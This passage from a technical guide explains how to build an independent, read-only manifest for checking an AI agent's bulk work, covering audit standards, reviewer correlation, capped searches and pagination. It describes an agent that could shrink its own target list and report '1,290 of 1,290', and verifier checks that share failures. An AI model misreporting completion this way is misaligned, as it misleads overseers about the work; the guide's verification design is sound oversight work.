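where n is the number of reviewers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With three reviewers and a correlation of 0.56, the effective number is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. If all the reviewers make exactly the same errors, ρ is 1 and the effective number is 1, however many there are. Missing items can push a group toward this extreme. In Jeffries's test, reviewers from three companies all accepted the same ten false answers about capped results.

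Using reviewers of different strength can reduce the overlap. Adding five smaller open-weight models to six leading ones raised the effective number of reviewers from 1.9 to 3.8. But these reviewers all had the two responses they were comparing. More varied reviewers wouldn't make up for the lack of a ticket total if none of them had received it.

A second agent is much more useful if it can examine something the first could not. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an agent that recorded three clips when the task called for one video. Two other verification methods approved the run, but a verifier that read the computer's media store afterward found the extra clips. Jeffries gave coding agents the source code of the archive's tools, and they found the result cap that the reviewers had missed, as well as a search tool that fetched five results but returned only three.

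## What makes a manifest independent of the agent?

A manifest is independent of the agent if an item can drop out of the agent's listing and still appear in the manifest. Financial auditors have long worked on a version of this problem, because they often have to find sales or debts that a company never recorded.

### How auditors look for missing records

Suppose a company shipped 1,000 orders last year but recorded only 960 of them as sales. If an auditor picks sales from the ledger and looks for the shipping document behind each one, none will be missing, whether the auditor checks 60 sales or all 960. But if the auditor picks 60 shipping documents at random and looks for each one in the ledger, there is a 92% chance that at least one will have no entry.

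The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of US public companies. Its standard *AS 2315* requires an auditor looking for omitted items to select from a source that includes them, and also uses shipping documents as its example.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues similar rules. New Zealand's edition of its evidence standard, XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), conforms to the international ISA 500 and covers the case of a company that may have understated its debts to suppliers. Testing the recorded debts "would not be relevant", but suppliers' statements and unpaid invoices may be relevant.

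Auditors also have to check the lists that companies give them. ISA 500 requires evidence, where necessary, that such information is accurate and complete. When auditors draw a sample, the UK edition of ISA 530, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2022), calls for evidence that the population they draw it from is complete. In the US, the PCAOB's *AS 1105* lets the auditor test either the accuracy and completeness of the information or the company's controls over it.

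The IAASB is revising ISA 500, but the current wording still applies. Comments on the IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) close on December 15, 2026, and its *Summary Work Plan 2024 2027* (2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2027 as the target for the final text.

In a bulk job, the agent's list corresponds to the ledger. To check it, a company could start from a record created when a customer writes in, such as the mail server's log of messages to the support address, and look for the matching tickets on it. Audit standards are professional rules, so they don't show how often an agent's list is missing items. But their reasoning applies here because it doesn't depend on why an item is missing.

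### Degrees of independence

The table orders five ways of making a second list from least to most independent.

| How the second list is made | Failures it removes | Failures it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent tries again | Mistakes that vary between runs, such as copying errors | Anything the tools hide every time |
| Another agent uses the same tools | Habits of one model, such as never requesting a second page | Caps, missing flags and hidden items in the shared tools |
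| Fixed code calls the same interface | Flags dropped by the wrapper, shortened output and copying errors | The interface's own caps, permissions and index delays |
| A database query, administrator export or storage inventory | Search caps, gaps in the index and often permission limits | Items that never reached the source system, and a wrong filter |
| Another party keeps its own record | Items that the source system lost or never received | Gaps in the other party's record, and entries that don't match one to one |

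Asking the same agent again is a weak check because its report has the same gaps as its work. In the blog post *The AI agent that deleted 474 of my files was right*, an agent reported deleting 474 files. The blogger counted the deletions in the version history, a record separate from the agent's report, and the number matched.

A different model can find things the first one missed, but only if the tools they share return them. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the defects that AI reviewers found. The findings overlapped by 52.2% when the same model reviewed the work twice, and by 37% to 46% when different models reviewed it.

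Fixed code prevents losses between the interface and the model. It receives any total, flag or cursor that a wrapper would have dropped, but it can't restore what the interface itself leaves out. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools for agents, found that partial gaps in the interface and in the wrapper were the two main sources of failure. Fixed code would address only the gaps in the wrapper.

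An export or inventory can avoid the search interface, but it may have its own limits. For example, Jira Cloud's export stops at 10,000 items, so it would be a poor check on a larger project.

A record kept by another party is the closest equivalent to the shipping documents. In general, the PCAOB considers evidence from a knowledgeable, independent source more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. XRB also cautions that the source must be knowledgeable. A mail provider, for example, knows which messages arrived but not which became tickets, so its log would include spam and several messages about the same problem.

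An outside record can also lose its independence when it passes through the party being checked. If a company gives its auditor electronic information that came from someone else, the PCAOB expects the auditor to find out how the company handled it, and to test either the information for changes or the company's controls over that handling. Similarly, if an agent downloads the mail log and passes on only its own summary, that summary is another list built by the agent.

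### Shared causes of failure

Two lists can come from different tools and still miss the same items. Suppose the agent searches the 1,340-ticket queue month by month to get past the 1,000-result cap, while an engineer exports the queue with a script. Both use the same login, which doesn't have access to the legal department's 60 tickets, so both lists contain the same 1,280 tickets.

| What both lists use | What both can lose | A list that could reveal the gap |
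|---|---|---|
| Login | Items the account has no permission to view | One made with an administrator's account |
| Filter or saved view | Items the filter wrongly excludes | One without the filter, grouped by status |
| Search index | Recent changes and content the index doesn't cover | One read from the main database |
| Database copy or cache | Changes since the last update | One read from the main database |
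| Wrapper | Results beyond its cap | One requested directly from the source system |

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, measured how much a shared source matters. In their simulation, agents proposed actions such as restarting a job or changing a database's structure, and two checks by small language models both had to approve. The first check always used the same model and source. The researchers varied the second check and counted how often unsafe actions got through:

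| Second check | All faults | Shared source out of date | Every source out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% | 91.5% | 87.4% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% | 81.7% | 75.3% |
| Same model, independent source | 33.3% | 9.8% | 80.5% |
| Different model, independent source | 22.9% | 7.3% | 41.4% |

Changing the source lowered the approval rate by 40.9 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for changing the model. An independent source helps much less when it has the same fault, as the last column shows.

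The experiment tested outdated information rather than missing items. The effect also did not appear in a separate test on questions about financial tables, where one model rejected every answer and the other approved 17% of unsafe answers with the corrupted table and 20% with the correct one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an independent source helps only if the checker can interpret it. This matters less for a manifest, because ordinary code can compare two lists of identifiers.

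Independent sources also raise more false alarms. One of the models wrongly rejected 26.5% of safe actions with the independent source, up from 12.1% with the shared one. Two ticket lists made an hour apart would also differ for harmless reasons, since customers open and close tickets all the time. When two sources conflict, the PCAOB requires the auditor to do whatever is necessary to resolve the difference. A company should likewise look into the tickets that appear on only one list before deciding which list is wrong.

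It isn't possible to tell from the lists alone whether they share a cause of failure. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves a general version of this: identical reports can come from one source or from several independent ones, and the right level of confidence can differ. In Bara's notation, Θ is the unknown truth, R is the set of reports already received and Z is a new report. The new report adds nothing if

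I(Θ; Z | R) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. If every report in a set Y comes from the same evidence E, then I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E). However many agents read a shortened tool result, together they can't learn more from it than it contains.

Bara also tested a system that combined a language model's reports on synthetic documents as if the reports were independent. With one report, the system's uncertainty range contained the true value 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same evidence, it did so only 26.3% of the time. A method for spotting duplicate reports didn't solve the problem, because it responded to how similar the reports looked and hardly at all to how many sources they came from. Two ticket lists with different columns and sort orders could likewise look independent even if they came from the same source.

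In practice, each list should come with a record of how it was made, including the login, filter, data source and time. Zheng and colleagues recommend attaching similar information to every tool result and treating checks with the same origin as a single point of failure, even when different models perform them.

### When the agent writes the script

An agent can also write a script that lists the items, but it is less obvious whether the resulting manifest is independent.

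There are good arguments for accepting such a list. A script can save the identifiers directly to a file, which avoids losses from context limits and copying. A person can also read a short script and see where it stops, which is much easier than noticing from a list of 1,000 ticket numbers that 340 are missing. The PCAOB's option of testing controls instead of the data follows similar reasoning. Code written by people isn't always better, either. Official documentation includes a GitHub example that skips the 25 oldest issues and an Atlassian sample command without a loop.

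The main argument against treating a manifest as independent when the agent wrote the script that built it is that the script can contain the agent's mistakes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) gives an example in which generated code collects a user's Spotify playlists with a loop that always runs ten times. The code runs without an error but returns only 10 of 23 playlists. According to the paper, the fixed limit was a precaution against an endless loop.

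The suggested fix is to keep requesting pages until one comes back empty. That works for the playlists, but in Jira Data Center it could cut the list off at 10,000 issues. A reviewer therefore has to know how the source system marks the end of a list.

Agents may also fail to look for more pages unless prompted. In *Self-Harness* (2026), which has harnesses improve themselves, an agent read only the first page of a user's transactions. The revised harness included a rule to check for further pages before filtering or changing records, and the agent then continued through several pages.

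A script can also page correctly through the wrong set. If the agent takes "open tickets" to mean only those with the status "open", its script will leave out tickets marked "pending", and a reviewer who checks only the paging loop won't notice.

What matters most, then, is whether a person has checked the code and how it runs, not who wrote it:

| How the list is made | How independent it is |
|---|---|
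| The model types it out from tool results | Not independent |
| The agent writes and runs a script that nobody reads | Avoids copying errors, but depends on the agent's choice of login, filter and stopping rule |
| The agent writes a script, and a person reads it and runs it against the source system | As independent as other fixed code on the same interface |

The last row applies only if the person reads the login, filter, stopping rule and error handling as well as the loop, because any of these can shorten the list. The person should also run the script outside the agent's session and save the output directly, so that the harness can't truncate it and the agent can't change it. Even a careful reader can miss a mistake, so the list still needs to be checked against another source.

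### Who should define the population

Auditors call the source set the "population". The FRC defines it as the data "about which the auditor wishes to draw conclusions", so it depends on the purpose of the work, which the source system can't supply.

Suppose the queue has 1,340 tickets marked "open" and 210 marked "pending" because the company is waiting for customers to reply. If the support manager wants every unresolved ticket categorized, the source set has 1,550 tickets. A complete list of the open tickets would have a manifest recall of 86.5%, and fetching more pages of results wouldn't improve it.

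The person who will rely on the result, here the support manager, should own this definition. An engineer can turn it into a query, and the agent can point out cases it leaves unclear, such as duplicates or spam. But the manager should decide those cases because they know what the categories are for.

Without a clear owner, a list can go out of date. The blogger who checked the 474 deletions also had eight agents convert eight repositories in parallel. Each accurately reported success, but none updated the shared tracking document, because each assumed the others might be editing it. Another project's month-old notes listed 14 repositories as still needing work, but some no longer did, and several new ones weren't on the list.

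*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system that explicitly assigns each task a responsible owner and an accountable party. Agents can propose that a task is complete, but a separate checker with read-only access decides, and it doesn't accept unclear cases.

Nguyen and Tran's figures also show why someone needs to be responsible for the total number of tasks. The checks succeeded in 1,791 of 1,800 recorded events (99.5%), but Nguyen and Tran couldn't calculate what share of all tasks the system had checked. They present the system as a case study, which doesn't show that this arrangement produces better work.

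### Why the manifest should be read-only

An agent that can edit the manifest can change the total its work is measured against. Suppose it starts with 1,340 tickets and 50 of them fail to open. It might delete those 50 as invalid and report "1,290 of 1,290". It could do this without meaning to mislead, since removing bad rows is a normal part of cleaning data. If the agent can't edit the manifest, checking its work against the manifest shows 1,290 of 1,340 completed and identifies the 50 that need attention.

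The agent can record the status of each ticket in a separate log and suggest changes to the list in another file. For example, it might suggest adding 20 unlisted tickets that it found through links, or removing an entry that looks like a duplicate. The owner can then accept or reject each suggestion, and the original list stays intact.

File permissions that prevent the agent from editing the manifest protect it better than an instruction not to. An agent with command-line access can usually change any file its account can write to, so the manifest should belong to a different account or sit in storage the agent can only read.

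Code outside the agent should also compare the finished work with the manifest. In one test, Zheng and colleagues gave agents another look at the data and one chance to revise 192 unsafe proposals. When the agents looked at data with the same origin, 92.2% of the proposals were still unsafe, compared with 69.8% when they looked at the independent source. The agents used small models (8 to 10 billion parameters), and stronger ones might respond better. But the result is a reason not to assume that an agent will process every ticket just because it received the full list.

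## How is an independent manifest built, step by step?

To build an independent manifest, someone first defines exactly which items belong on it. A program outside the agent then lists those items from the source system and saves their identifiers to a file. The agent starts only when that file is final. For example, a company might want an agent to categorize every support ticket from 2025. There are 3,350 tickets, but nobody knows this at the start, and the ticket system's search returns at most 1,000 results per query.

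### Define the population in one sentence

The definition should be precise enough that any two people would agree on whether a given ticket belongs. "All 2025 tickets" isn't, because it leaves open what to do with spam and which time zone decides when the year ends. A testable version would be:

> The manifest covers every ticket created from 00:00 UTC on January 1, 2025, up to but not including 00:00 UTC on January 1, 2026, in any department and with any status, except tickets already deleted or marked as spam at 09:00 UTC on December 1, 2026.

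The sentence also has to name the right unit. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (Kozłowski, 2026) examined a test of AI models on chest X-rays that was meant to have 30 independent cases. Two patients had each contributed two studies, so the test covered only 28 people. A support team similarly has to choose whether to count tickets, customers or individual messages.

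The cutoff is the latest time in the definition. Creation times don't change, so a program can apply the creation-time condition whenever it runs, but whether a record is labeled spam or deleted can change. If membership depends on something that changes often, such as which tickets are open, the program has to make the list at the cutoff or use a source system that keeps a history.

One cutoff date should apply to the whole list. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (2025), a study of code review on GitHub, used October 9, 2024 as the cutoff for every repository, regardless of when the researchers downloaded it. Otherwise, repositories downloaded later would have included more recent activity, which could have distorted the trends.

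It also helps to set the cutoff a little before the listing starts. Zendesk says that new tickets can take up to a few minutes to appear in its search, so setting the cutoff an hour before the listing should give the index enough time to catch up. But a ticket deleted during that hour belongs to the population and no longer appears in the search. If the source system has a deletion log, the program should read that too.

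### Choose the source and the login

The list should come from the system of record, where people create and change the items and which other copies follow. For tickets, this is the ticket system itself, not a dashboard that copies its data overnight. An export or a database query is usually better than a search, because it depends less on the search's result limits and index.

Zendesk, for instance, has a separate export interface that accepts search filters, uses a cursor and continues past 1,000 results. With it, the company could list all 3,350 tickets without splitting its search. Even at 100 tickets per request, that would take 34 requests, and the interface allows 100 per minute.

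A search index can omit matches even when their number is well below its cap on results. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in the software that runs AI models, searched for six terms in GitHub's copy of the CVE List, a public catalog of software vulnerabilities. The searches reported 713 matches but returned 693 records. No term had more than 332 matches, so the cap of 1,000 didn't cause the shortfall. The researchers published the shortfall for each term. They read the contents of each record from a fixed version of the catalog, and searching that version's files directly would probably have avoided the gap.

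The login should be read-only, so that a mistake in the listing program can't alter the tickets, and it should have access to every item. Frees recommends applying the same access filter to the stated total as to the results. This is sensible for security, but it means that a restricted login gets a total that leaves out the items it can't access. Before the listing starts, an administrator should check the login's permissions and use the login to open a known ticket from each restricted department.

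### Read every page

The following loop collects all the results of one query. It works for any source system that returns a cursor.

```
list_all(query):
    items  = {}            # one entry per identifier
    rows   = 0             # rows received, duplicates included
    total  = none          # the source's stated total
    used   = {}            # cursors received so far
    cursor = none

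    repeat:
        page = request(query, cursor)
        if page is an error or is marked incomplete:
            retry a few times, then STOP WITH AN ERROR
        if total is none:
            total = page.total
        for each item in page:
            rows = rows + 1
            items[item.id] = item
        cursor = page.next_cursor
        if cursor is empty:
            return items, rows, total
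        if cursor is in used:
            STOP WITH AN ERROR
        add cursor to used
```

The loop continues through short or empty pages and ends normally only when the source system stops sending a cursor, or token. Google's design rules for its own interfaces make an empty token the only signal that a collection has ended. Google also specifies that programs that fetch pages automatically should change only the token between requests. Changing the filter or sort order partway through could make the program skip items.

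The check for repeated cursors prevents an endless loop. According to Mixpeek's documentation, an earlier version of its example sent the cursor back under a name the server didn't recognize. The server ignored the cursor without returning an error, so the loop ran forever. The check would have stopped the program after the second page.

Stopping on errors matters even more, and error codes can be misleading. According to Sourcegraph's *GitHub API Oddities*, GitHub rejects requests that come too fast with code 403, which usually means "forbidden", instead of 429, the usual code for too many requests. A program that treated 403 as a permission error and skipped those results would lose them. The loop should therefore treat every unfamiliar response as a failure and never save a partial list as a finished manifest.

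Storing items by identifier removes duplicates automatically, but the program should still compare the number of rows with the number of identifiers. If it received 3,360 rows and kept 3,350 identifiers, ten rows were duplicates. Duplicates can be a sign that the program also missed items, so listing everything again is safer than dropping the ten rows and continuing.

The program saves the stated total without adjusting it. Google's rules allow this figure to be an estimate, so the manifest should also record whether the source system describes it as exact.

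### Split searches that reach the cap

If the company has only the capped search, it can divide the year into ranges small enough for the search to return in full. Whenever a query returns as many results as the cap allows, the program divides its range and runs each part as a new query. For the 2025 tickets, this takes eight queries:

| Creation date | Tickets returned | Next step |
|---|---|---|
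| All of 2025 | 1,000 | Split into quarters |
| January to March | 640 | Keep |
| April to June | 980 | Keep |
| July to September | 1,000 | Split into months |
| July | 410 | Keep |
| August | 450 | Keep |
| September | 340 | Keep |
| October to December | 530 | Keep |

Searching by quarter returns 3,150 tickets, but the third-quarter search reached the cap. Searching that quarter month by month returns 1,200 tickets, 200 more than before, which brings the total to 3,350. A list built from the quarterly searches alone would include 94% of the tickets, and its length wouldn't look wrong. If the search returned the newest tickets first, all 200 missing tickets would be from July, nearly half of that month's total.

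A query that returns exactly 1,000 results might be complete. The program should split it anyway, since a few extra queries cost little.

In Zendesk, a request past the cap returns an error, which would stop the page loop partway through the third quarter. The program can avoid this by reading the total on the first page and splitting immediately if it is above 1,000. If the source system gives no total, the program has to split when it gets either that error or exactly 1,000 results.

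*Optimal Algorithms for Crawling a Hidden Database in the Web* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) studies the method mathematically. It assumes a server that returns at most k results per query and signals when there are more. A query with k matches or fewer is "resolved", and one with more "overflows". When a query on the range x₁ to x₂ overflows, the program splits it at some value x into two queries, one from x₁ to x − 1 and one from x to x₂. It repeats this until every query is resolved.

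Halving the range each time is simple but can waste queries when items bunch together, as tickets do after an outage. Sheng and colleagues instead sort the k returned results and split the range at the middle one, so that each new query covers at least k/4 items. With a single numeric field such as a date, the number of queries then grows in proportion to n/k, where n is the number of items, and no method can do better by more than a constant factor. In their tests, about 200 queries were enough to collect 69,768 car listings with a cap of 1,000 results per query, compared with a minimum possible of 70.

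Most collectors split their searches by date. Sourcegraph, which makes code-search software, halves the range of creation dates until a search returns no more than 1,000 repositories. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) narrows the dates in a similar way. Any other field that the search can filter by range will also work. In *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026), Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues split a search for workflow files by file size, with ranges such as 48,001 to 60,000 bytes. They kept splitting until the search reported fewer than 1,000 matches for every range, and found 4,533 different files.

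The field should not change during the listing. Splitting by date of last update carries the same risk as sorting by it, because a reply can move an unread ticket into a range the program has already finished.

When the source system reports a total for the unsplit query, the parts should add up to it. *TensorBound* used this approach for two projects with 1,869 and 3,908 issues, splitting each search by year from 2008 to 2026. No year had more than 728 issues, and for both projects the number of issues retrieved matched the sum of the yearly totals. The log also included years with zero results, which shows that the program ran those queries. If a year were missing from the log, the program might never have searched it.

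### Boundaries, missing dates and crowded values

Overlapping ranges produce duplicates, and gaps between ranges lose items. In *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026) counted merged pull requests in two fast-growing projects. For months with more than 1,000, they split the search into the 1st to the 15th and the 15th to the end of the month, so both halves include the 15th. Their description of the data collection doesn't mention removing duplicates. The busiest month had 1,413 pull requests, or about 47 a day.

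The safest ranges include their start and exclude their end, so July runs from July 1, 00:00 up to but not including August 1, 00:00. If a search includes both ends, the program can let neighboring ranges overlap slightly and remove duplicates by identifier. It should then compare the stated total with the number of unique identifiers, since the sum of the range counts will be too high.

Every boundary also needs the same time zone. Suppose the query for the third quarter ends at midnight UTC and the next one starts at midnight in New York. New York is four hours behind UTC on that date, so neither query covers tickets from those four hours. GitHub's *Searching for repositories* explains that a date filter can include the hour, minute, second and offset from UTC. Including them removes the ambiguity and lets a program split a busy day into several queries.

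An item with no value in the chosen field won't appear in any range. People often leave fields such as a due date or document date blank, so the program should run one more query for items where the field is empty. If the search can't do that, comparing the ranges with the unsplit total can at least show whether any items are missing. For example, if the unsplit query returns a total of 3,362 tickets and the ranges contain 3,350, there are 12 left to find.

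Sometimes more items share a single value than the cap allows. If the company moved 2,400 tickets from an old system in one batch, they might all have the same creation time, and no date range can separate them. The program then has to keep the creation time constant and split by a second field, such as department. Sheng and colleagues do the same when many results share one value. If one department still has more than 1,000 of those tickets, the program adds a third field.

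This fails if more than k items are identical in every field that the search can filter. The server could then leave out the same item every time, so no series of queries would be certain to find it. The company would need another way to list the items, such as an export or a database query.

For *PQC-Corpus*, Dip, Fakorede and Farooq (2026) collected the development history of 179 GitHub repositories. GitHub's interface lists at most 250 commits (saved sets of code changes) for each pull request, so they rebuilt the list from the repository's own version history for the 23 pull requests over this limit. Their program accepted a rebuilt list only if its length matched GitHub's count and it contained every commit that the interface had returned. The first condition tests whether any commits are missing, and the second tests whether the list comes from the same pull request. The rebuilt lists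 added 23,075 commits beyond the limit, or 28.5% of all the links between pull requests and commits in the dataset.

Splitting doesn't solve every problem with paging. Sourcegraph found that GitHub can return the same results in a different order from one search to the next, so repeated runs miss repositories that earlier ones found. This gets worse with more pages, so narrower date ranges, which have fewer pages each, reduce the problem. If a range fits on one page, no items can be lost between pages, but at 100 results per page, 3,350 tickets would need at least 34 ranges.

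### What to record

A list of ticket numbers is enough to count the work. Three more fields in each row let you find each item again, check whether it has changed, and check whether the agent received all of it.

| Field in each row | For a ticket | For a file | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable identifier | Ticket number | File ID, or path if there is none | Matching the list to the work |
| Location | Web address | Full path | Opening the item |
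| Version or checksum | Time of last update | Checksum | Detecting later changes |
| Size | Number of messages | Number of bytes | Detecting partial reads |

A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents and that changes when the contents change. The identifier should be one that the source system never reuses or edits, so a ticket's subject line or its position in the search results would be a poor choice.

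The size field is easy to overlook, but if the manifest records that a ticket has 60 messages, a program can detect when the agent's tool returned only 20.

The header describes how the program made the list:

- the sentence that defines the population, including the cutoff
- every query, including those with no results, and how many items each returned
- the login and its permissions
- the source system's stated total, and whether it is exact or an estimate
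- the number of rows received and the number of different identifiers
- when the listing started and finished

A reader needs to know both the listing time and the cutoff. *TensorBound* gives the retrieval times for its vulnerability records, which span half an hour on September 25, 2026, and the fixed version of the catalog they came from. If someone later finds a record that isn't on the list, they can check whether it was already in that version.

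### BagIt as a model

A company can use an existing file format for this. *The BagIt File Packaging Format (V1.0)* (Kunze, Littman and colleagues, 2018), also known as RFC 8493, describes one that the Library of Congress and many university libraries use to store and transfer digital collections. A "bag" is a folder that holds the files, a manifest and some descriptive text files. Each line of the manifest contains a checksum and a file path, and the manifest must list every file exactly once.

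An optional file describes the whole bag, with details such as the date and the organization that sent it. One of its fields, Payload-Oxum, combines the total number of bytes with the number of files. In the specification's example, 279164409832.1198 means 279,164,409,832 bytes in 1,198 files. A recipient can quickly check both numbers against the folder before starting the much slower work of calculating every checksum.

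A bag can also list files it doesn't contain yet. For each one, a file named fetch.txt gives the web address, the length in bytes and its path in the bag. This is close to what an agent needs, since the tickets or documents usually stay in the source system until the agent opens them.

BagIt defines a bag as "complete" if it has all the required parts, every file on its manifest is present, and every file present is on its manifest. A complete bag is "valid" if the checksums also match. Both definitions compare the bag only with its own manifest. If an archive holds 1,340 files and someone packs 1,000 of them, the result can be a complete and valid bag, because nothing in it refers to the other 340. That is reasonable for a format meant to show that files survived storage or transfer, but a valid bag is not evidence that its manifest lists every file in the archive.

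The specification lets users add their own fields, so the company can include the query, the cutoff, the login and the source system's total. These fields connect the bag to the source system, but BagIt's own checks ignore them.

Kunze and colleagues also warn about file names that look identical but aren't. A computer can store the "ú" in "Núñez" as one character or as a "u" followed by an accent, and some systems convert one form to the other. A program that compares the two forms will report the file as missing even though it is in the folder. The program should convert all the names to the same form before comparing lists.

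### Freeze the list and hand it out in batches

Once the listing is finished, the program saves the manifest where the agent can read but not change it. It also calculates a checksum of the manifest and stores the checksum elsewhere. BagIt's designers say the format doesn't protect against deliberate tampering, since someone who can edit both the files and the manifest can make them agree. A separately stored checksum would reveal the edit to the manifest.

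The program should save a fixed list of identifiers, not just the query. Frees describes both options for large reports. A saved query gives fresher results each time, which suits a dashboard, but if a company reran it halfway through a job, the agent could be working from a different list.

If the owner decides to exclude some items, the full list should stay unchanged, with the exclusions and their reasons in a separate file. Dip and colleagues published both a full and a filtered version of their dataset, and gave the reason for removing each of the 66,632 commits and 26 issues. Because they kept both versions, they could also measure how filtering affected the links between issues and commits. Filtering removed less than 1% of the issues, but only 59% of the issues that could be traced through a pull request to a commit were still traceable afterward.

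The agent doesn't need to see the whole manifest at once. Split into batches of 50, the 3,350 tickets make 67 batches, which ordinary code can send one at a time. Labeling each batch with its number and the total, such as "12 of 67", makes a lost batch obvious. BagIt has a field that numbers bags in a group the same way, such as "1 of 15". The code takes each batch from the frozen file, never from a new search.

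For each batch, the agent returns one status per identifier. The code checks that each of the 50 identifiers came back exactly once and that no others did. If one is missing, the code sends it again. The code should also save its progress after every batch, so that a crash in batch 40 doesn't force the job to start over or leave it unclear which tickets are done.

For some jobs, the agent needs to know what the whole collection looks like, such as when it must choose categories before it starts. Frees proposes that a tool return a small sample, typically 10 to 100 records, along with the total and a link to the complete set. The agent can plan from the sample while a program uses the link to fetch the rest.

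### Record what changes after the cutoff

Freezing the list doesn't freeze the tickets. During a job that takes several days, customers will reply to some, staff will merge or delete others, and new ones will arrive. The manifest stays the same, and a separate log records what happened:

| Event after the cutoff | What the log records | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| A new item appears | Its identifier, on a list for the next run | None |
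| Someone deletes an item | "Deleted", with the time if known | Still counts |
| The agent can't open an item | "Unreadable", with the error and number of attempts | Still counts, as unfinished |
| Someone edits an item | The old and new versions | Still counts |
| Someone merges an item into another | "Merged", with the other identifier | Still counts |
| An item moves to another folder or department | Its new location | Still counts |

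Suppose staff delete 18 of the 3,350 tickets before the agent reaches them, and another 12 won't open. The report should then say that the agent categorized 3,320 of the 3,350 tickets, and that 18 were deleted and 12 were unreadable, so that every ticket is accounted for.

The manifest needs separate entries for "deleted" and "unreadable" because a deleted ticket usually needs no further action, while an unreadable one may open later or with a different login. If the source system gives the same "not found" error in both cases, as some do, the program should record the item as unreadable until it can confirm the deletion in a log or with an administrator.

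The owner has to decide in advance which version of an edited item counts. A new reply probably doesn't matter when the job is to categorize tickets. For a legal review of contracts, the agent may need the exact version from the cutoff, and the company should copy the files before the job starts. Dip and colleagues worked from frozen copies of their repositories, and when they had to download missing commits later, they put them in a second copy to keep the first unchanged.

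New items should stay off the current list even if they are easy to add. Otherwise the total keeps growing, and the job may never finish.

### An example with 300 planned reports

The chest X-ray benchmark that Kozłowski examined shows how a list of planned work exposes what is missing. The design called for five AI models to write reports on 30 studies, each with two prompts, which makes 30 × 5 × 2 = 300 reports. Anyone could list those 300 combinations in advance without a search.

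An earlier count had found 299 finished reports. Kozłowski checked each of the 300 combinations against the stored files and found only 297 reports that contained text. One file was missing, and two were empty even though both were marked "ok" in the log.

Finding these gaps took two checks. The first compared the files with the plan and found the missing file, because one row had no match. Comparing the 299 files with the 299 entries marked "ok" would have shown a perfect match. The second check looked at file sizes and found the two empty files, which the first had missed because they had the right names and were in the right places.

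The missing reports also affected the results. The original analysis compared the models' scores on each medical finding in each study. It dropped missing scores separately for each combination of model and prompt and lined up the rest by position. After the first gap, it could pair one model's score for one finding with another model's score for a different finding. When Kozłowski matched the scores by study and finding instead, the main test statistic changed from 154.73 to 182.29. The same error could occur with tickets if a program matched the agent's answers to the manifest by row number, because one skipped ticket would put every later category on the wrong ticket.

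Kozłowski recommends keeping a list of planned calls and requiring exactly one final record for each. A record counts as finished only if the output has content and the model's response ended normally. Empty, blocked, invalid and shortened outputs each get their own status, as do failed connections. These recommendations come from one project, and Kozłowski, who also designed the original benchmark, hasn't yet tested the full set on a new one.

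The plan couldn't show whether the reports answered the right question. A programming error had given one model the same prompt in both conditions, so 60 of the 300 calls didn't test what their labels indicated. All 60 produced reports that would have passed a check of names and sizes. To catch the error, each row of the plan would have needed a checksum of the intended prompt to compare with the prompt the program sent.

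## How can the manifest itself be tested for missing items?

Even a carefully built manifest can be missing items, for example because the login used to build it couldn't open one department's tickets. The table lists six tests, roughly from least to most effort. A company can start at the top and go further down when a missed item would cause serious problems.

| Test | What it needs | What it can miss |
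|---|---|---|
| Look for totals that match a limit | The number of rows each query returned | Gaps from permissions, filters or index delays |
| Compare totals | One number from another route | Missing items that extra items offset |
| Compare identifiers in both directions | A second list | Items that both lists lack |
| Look up known items | A few dozen items from outside the listing | Small gaps, and kinds of item not among those looked up |
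| Estimate the total from two lists | Two lists made independently | Items that neither list could include |
| Open a random sample of records not on the manifest | A range to draw from, and several hundred checks | Very small gaps, and records outside the range |

### Totals that match a limit

A list cut off by a limit often has a round number of items, such as exactly 20, 100 or 1,000. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, checked for this when listing the cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali to measure how many of them AI assistants never recommend. Google's search for nearby places returns at most 20 results, so Pitenin's program divided the map into small cells and treated any cell with exactly 20 venues as incomplete. It split each of those into four smaller cells and searched again, down to a minimum size of 130 meters. This took 760 requests and produced a final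 list of 4,776 venues. Pitenin notes that without the splitting, the list would have missed venues in the busiest areas.

A rough calculation shows how strong the sign is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a limit of 1,000 items cut a list short, and that a complete list is equally likely to have any length from 501 to 1,500. Only one complete list in 1,000 would then have exactly 1,000 items. If the list has exactly 1,000, the chance that the limit cut it short rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001), or about 99%. For a limit of 20, with complete lists of 0 to 40 items, the same calculation gives 82%, which is still high enough to justify another query.

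The check should use the number of rows each query returned, not the length of the finished manifest. If a program merges three queries that each stopped at 1,000 rows and then removes 126 duplicates, the manifest has 2,874 tickets, which looks like an ordinary total.

Receiving fewer records than the maximum requested is some evidence that a list is complete. *Measuring the Installed Base* (Rovai, 2026) compared Nordic catalogues of health data with a European standard. Its program requested up to 5,000 records from one Finnish catalogue and received 2,835. Rovai concluded that the list was complete, since a list cut off by the maximum would have had 5,000 records.

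This reasoning fails if the server applies its own lower cap. CKAN, software for running data catalogues, returns at most 1,000 datasets per search unless the site changes that limit, according to datHere's *package_search*. Reiche (2013), in *Is there a row limit of 1,000 for search requests?*, reported requesting 100,000 datasets from two public catalogues and never receiving more than 1,000. Rovai's test would have passed those lists because 1,000 is below 100,000. As with Google Drive, the server may cut the list short without returning an error.

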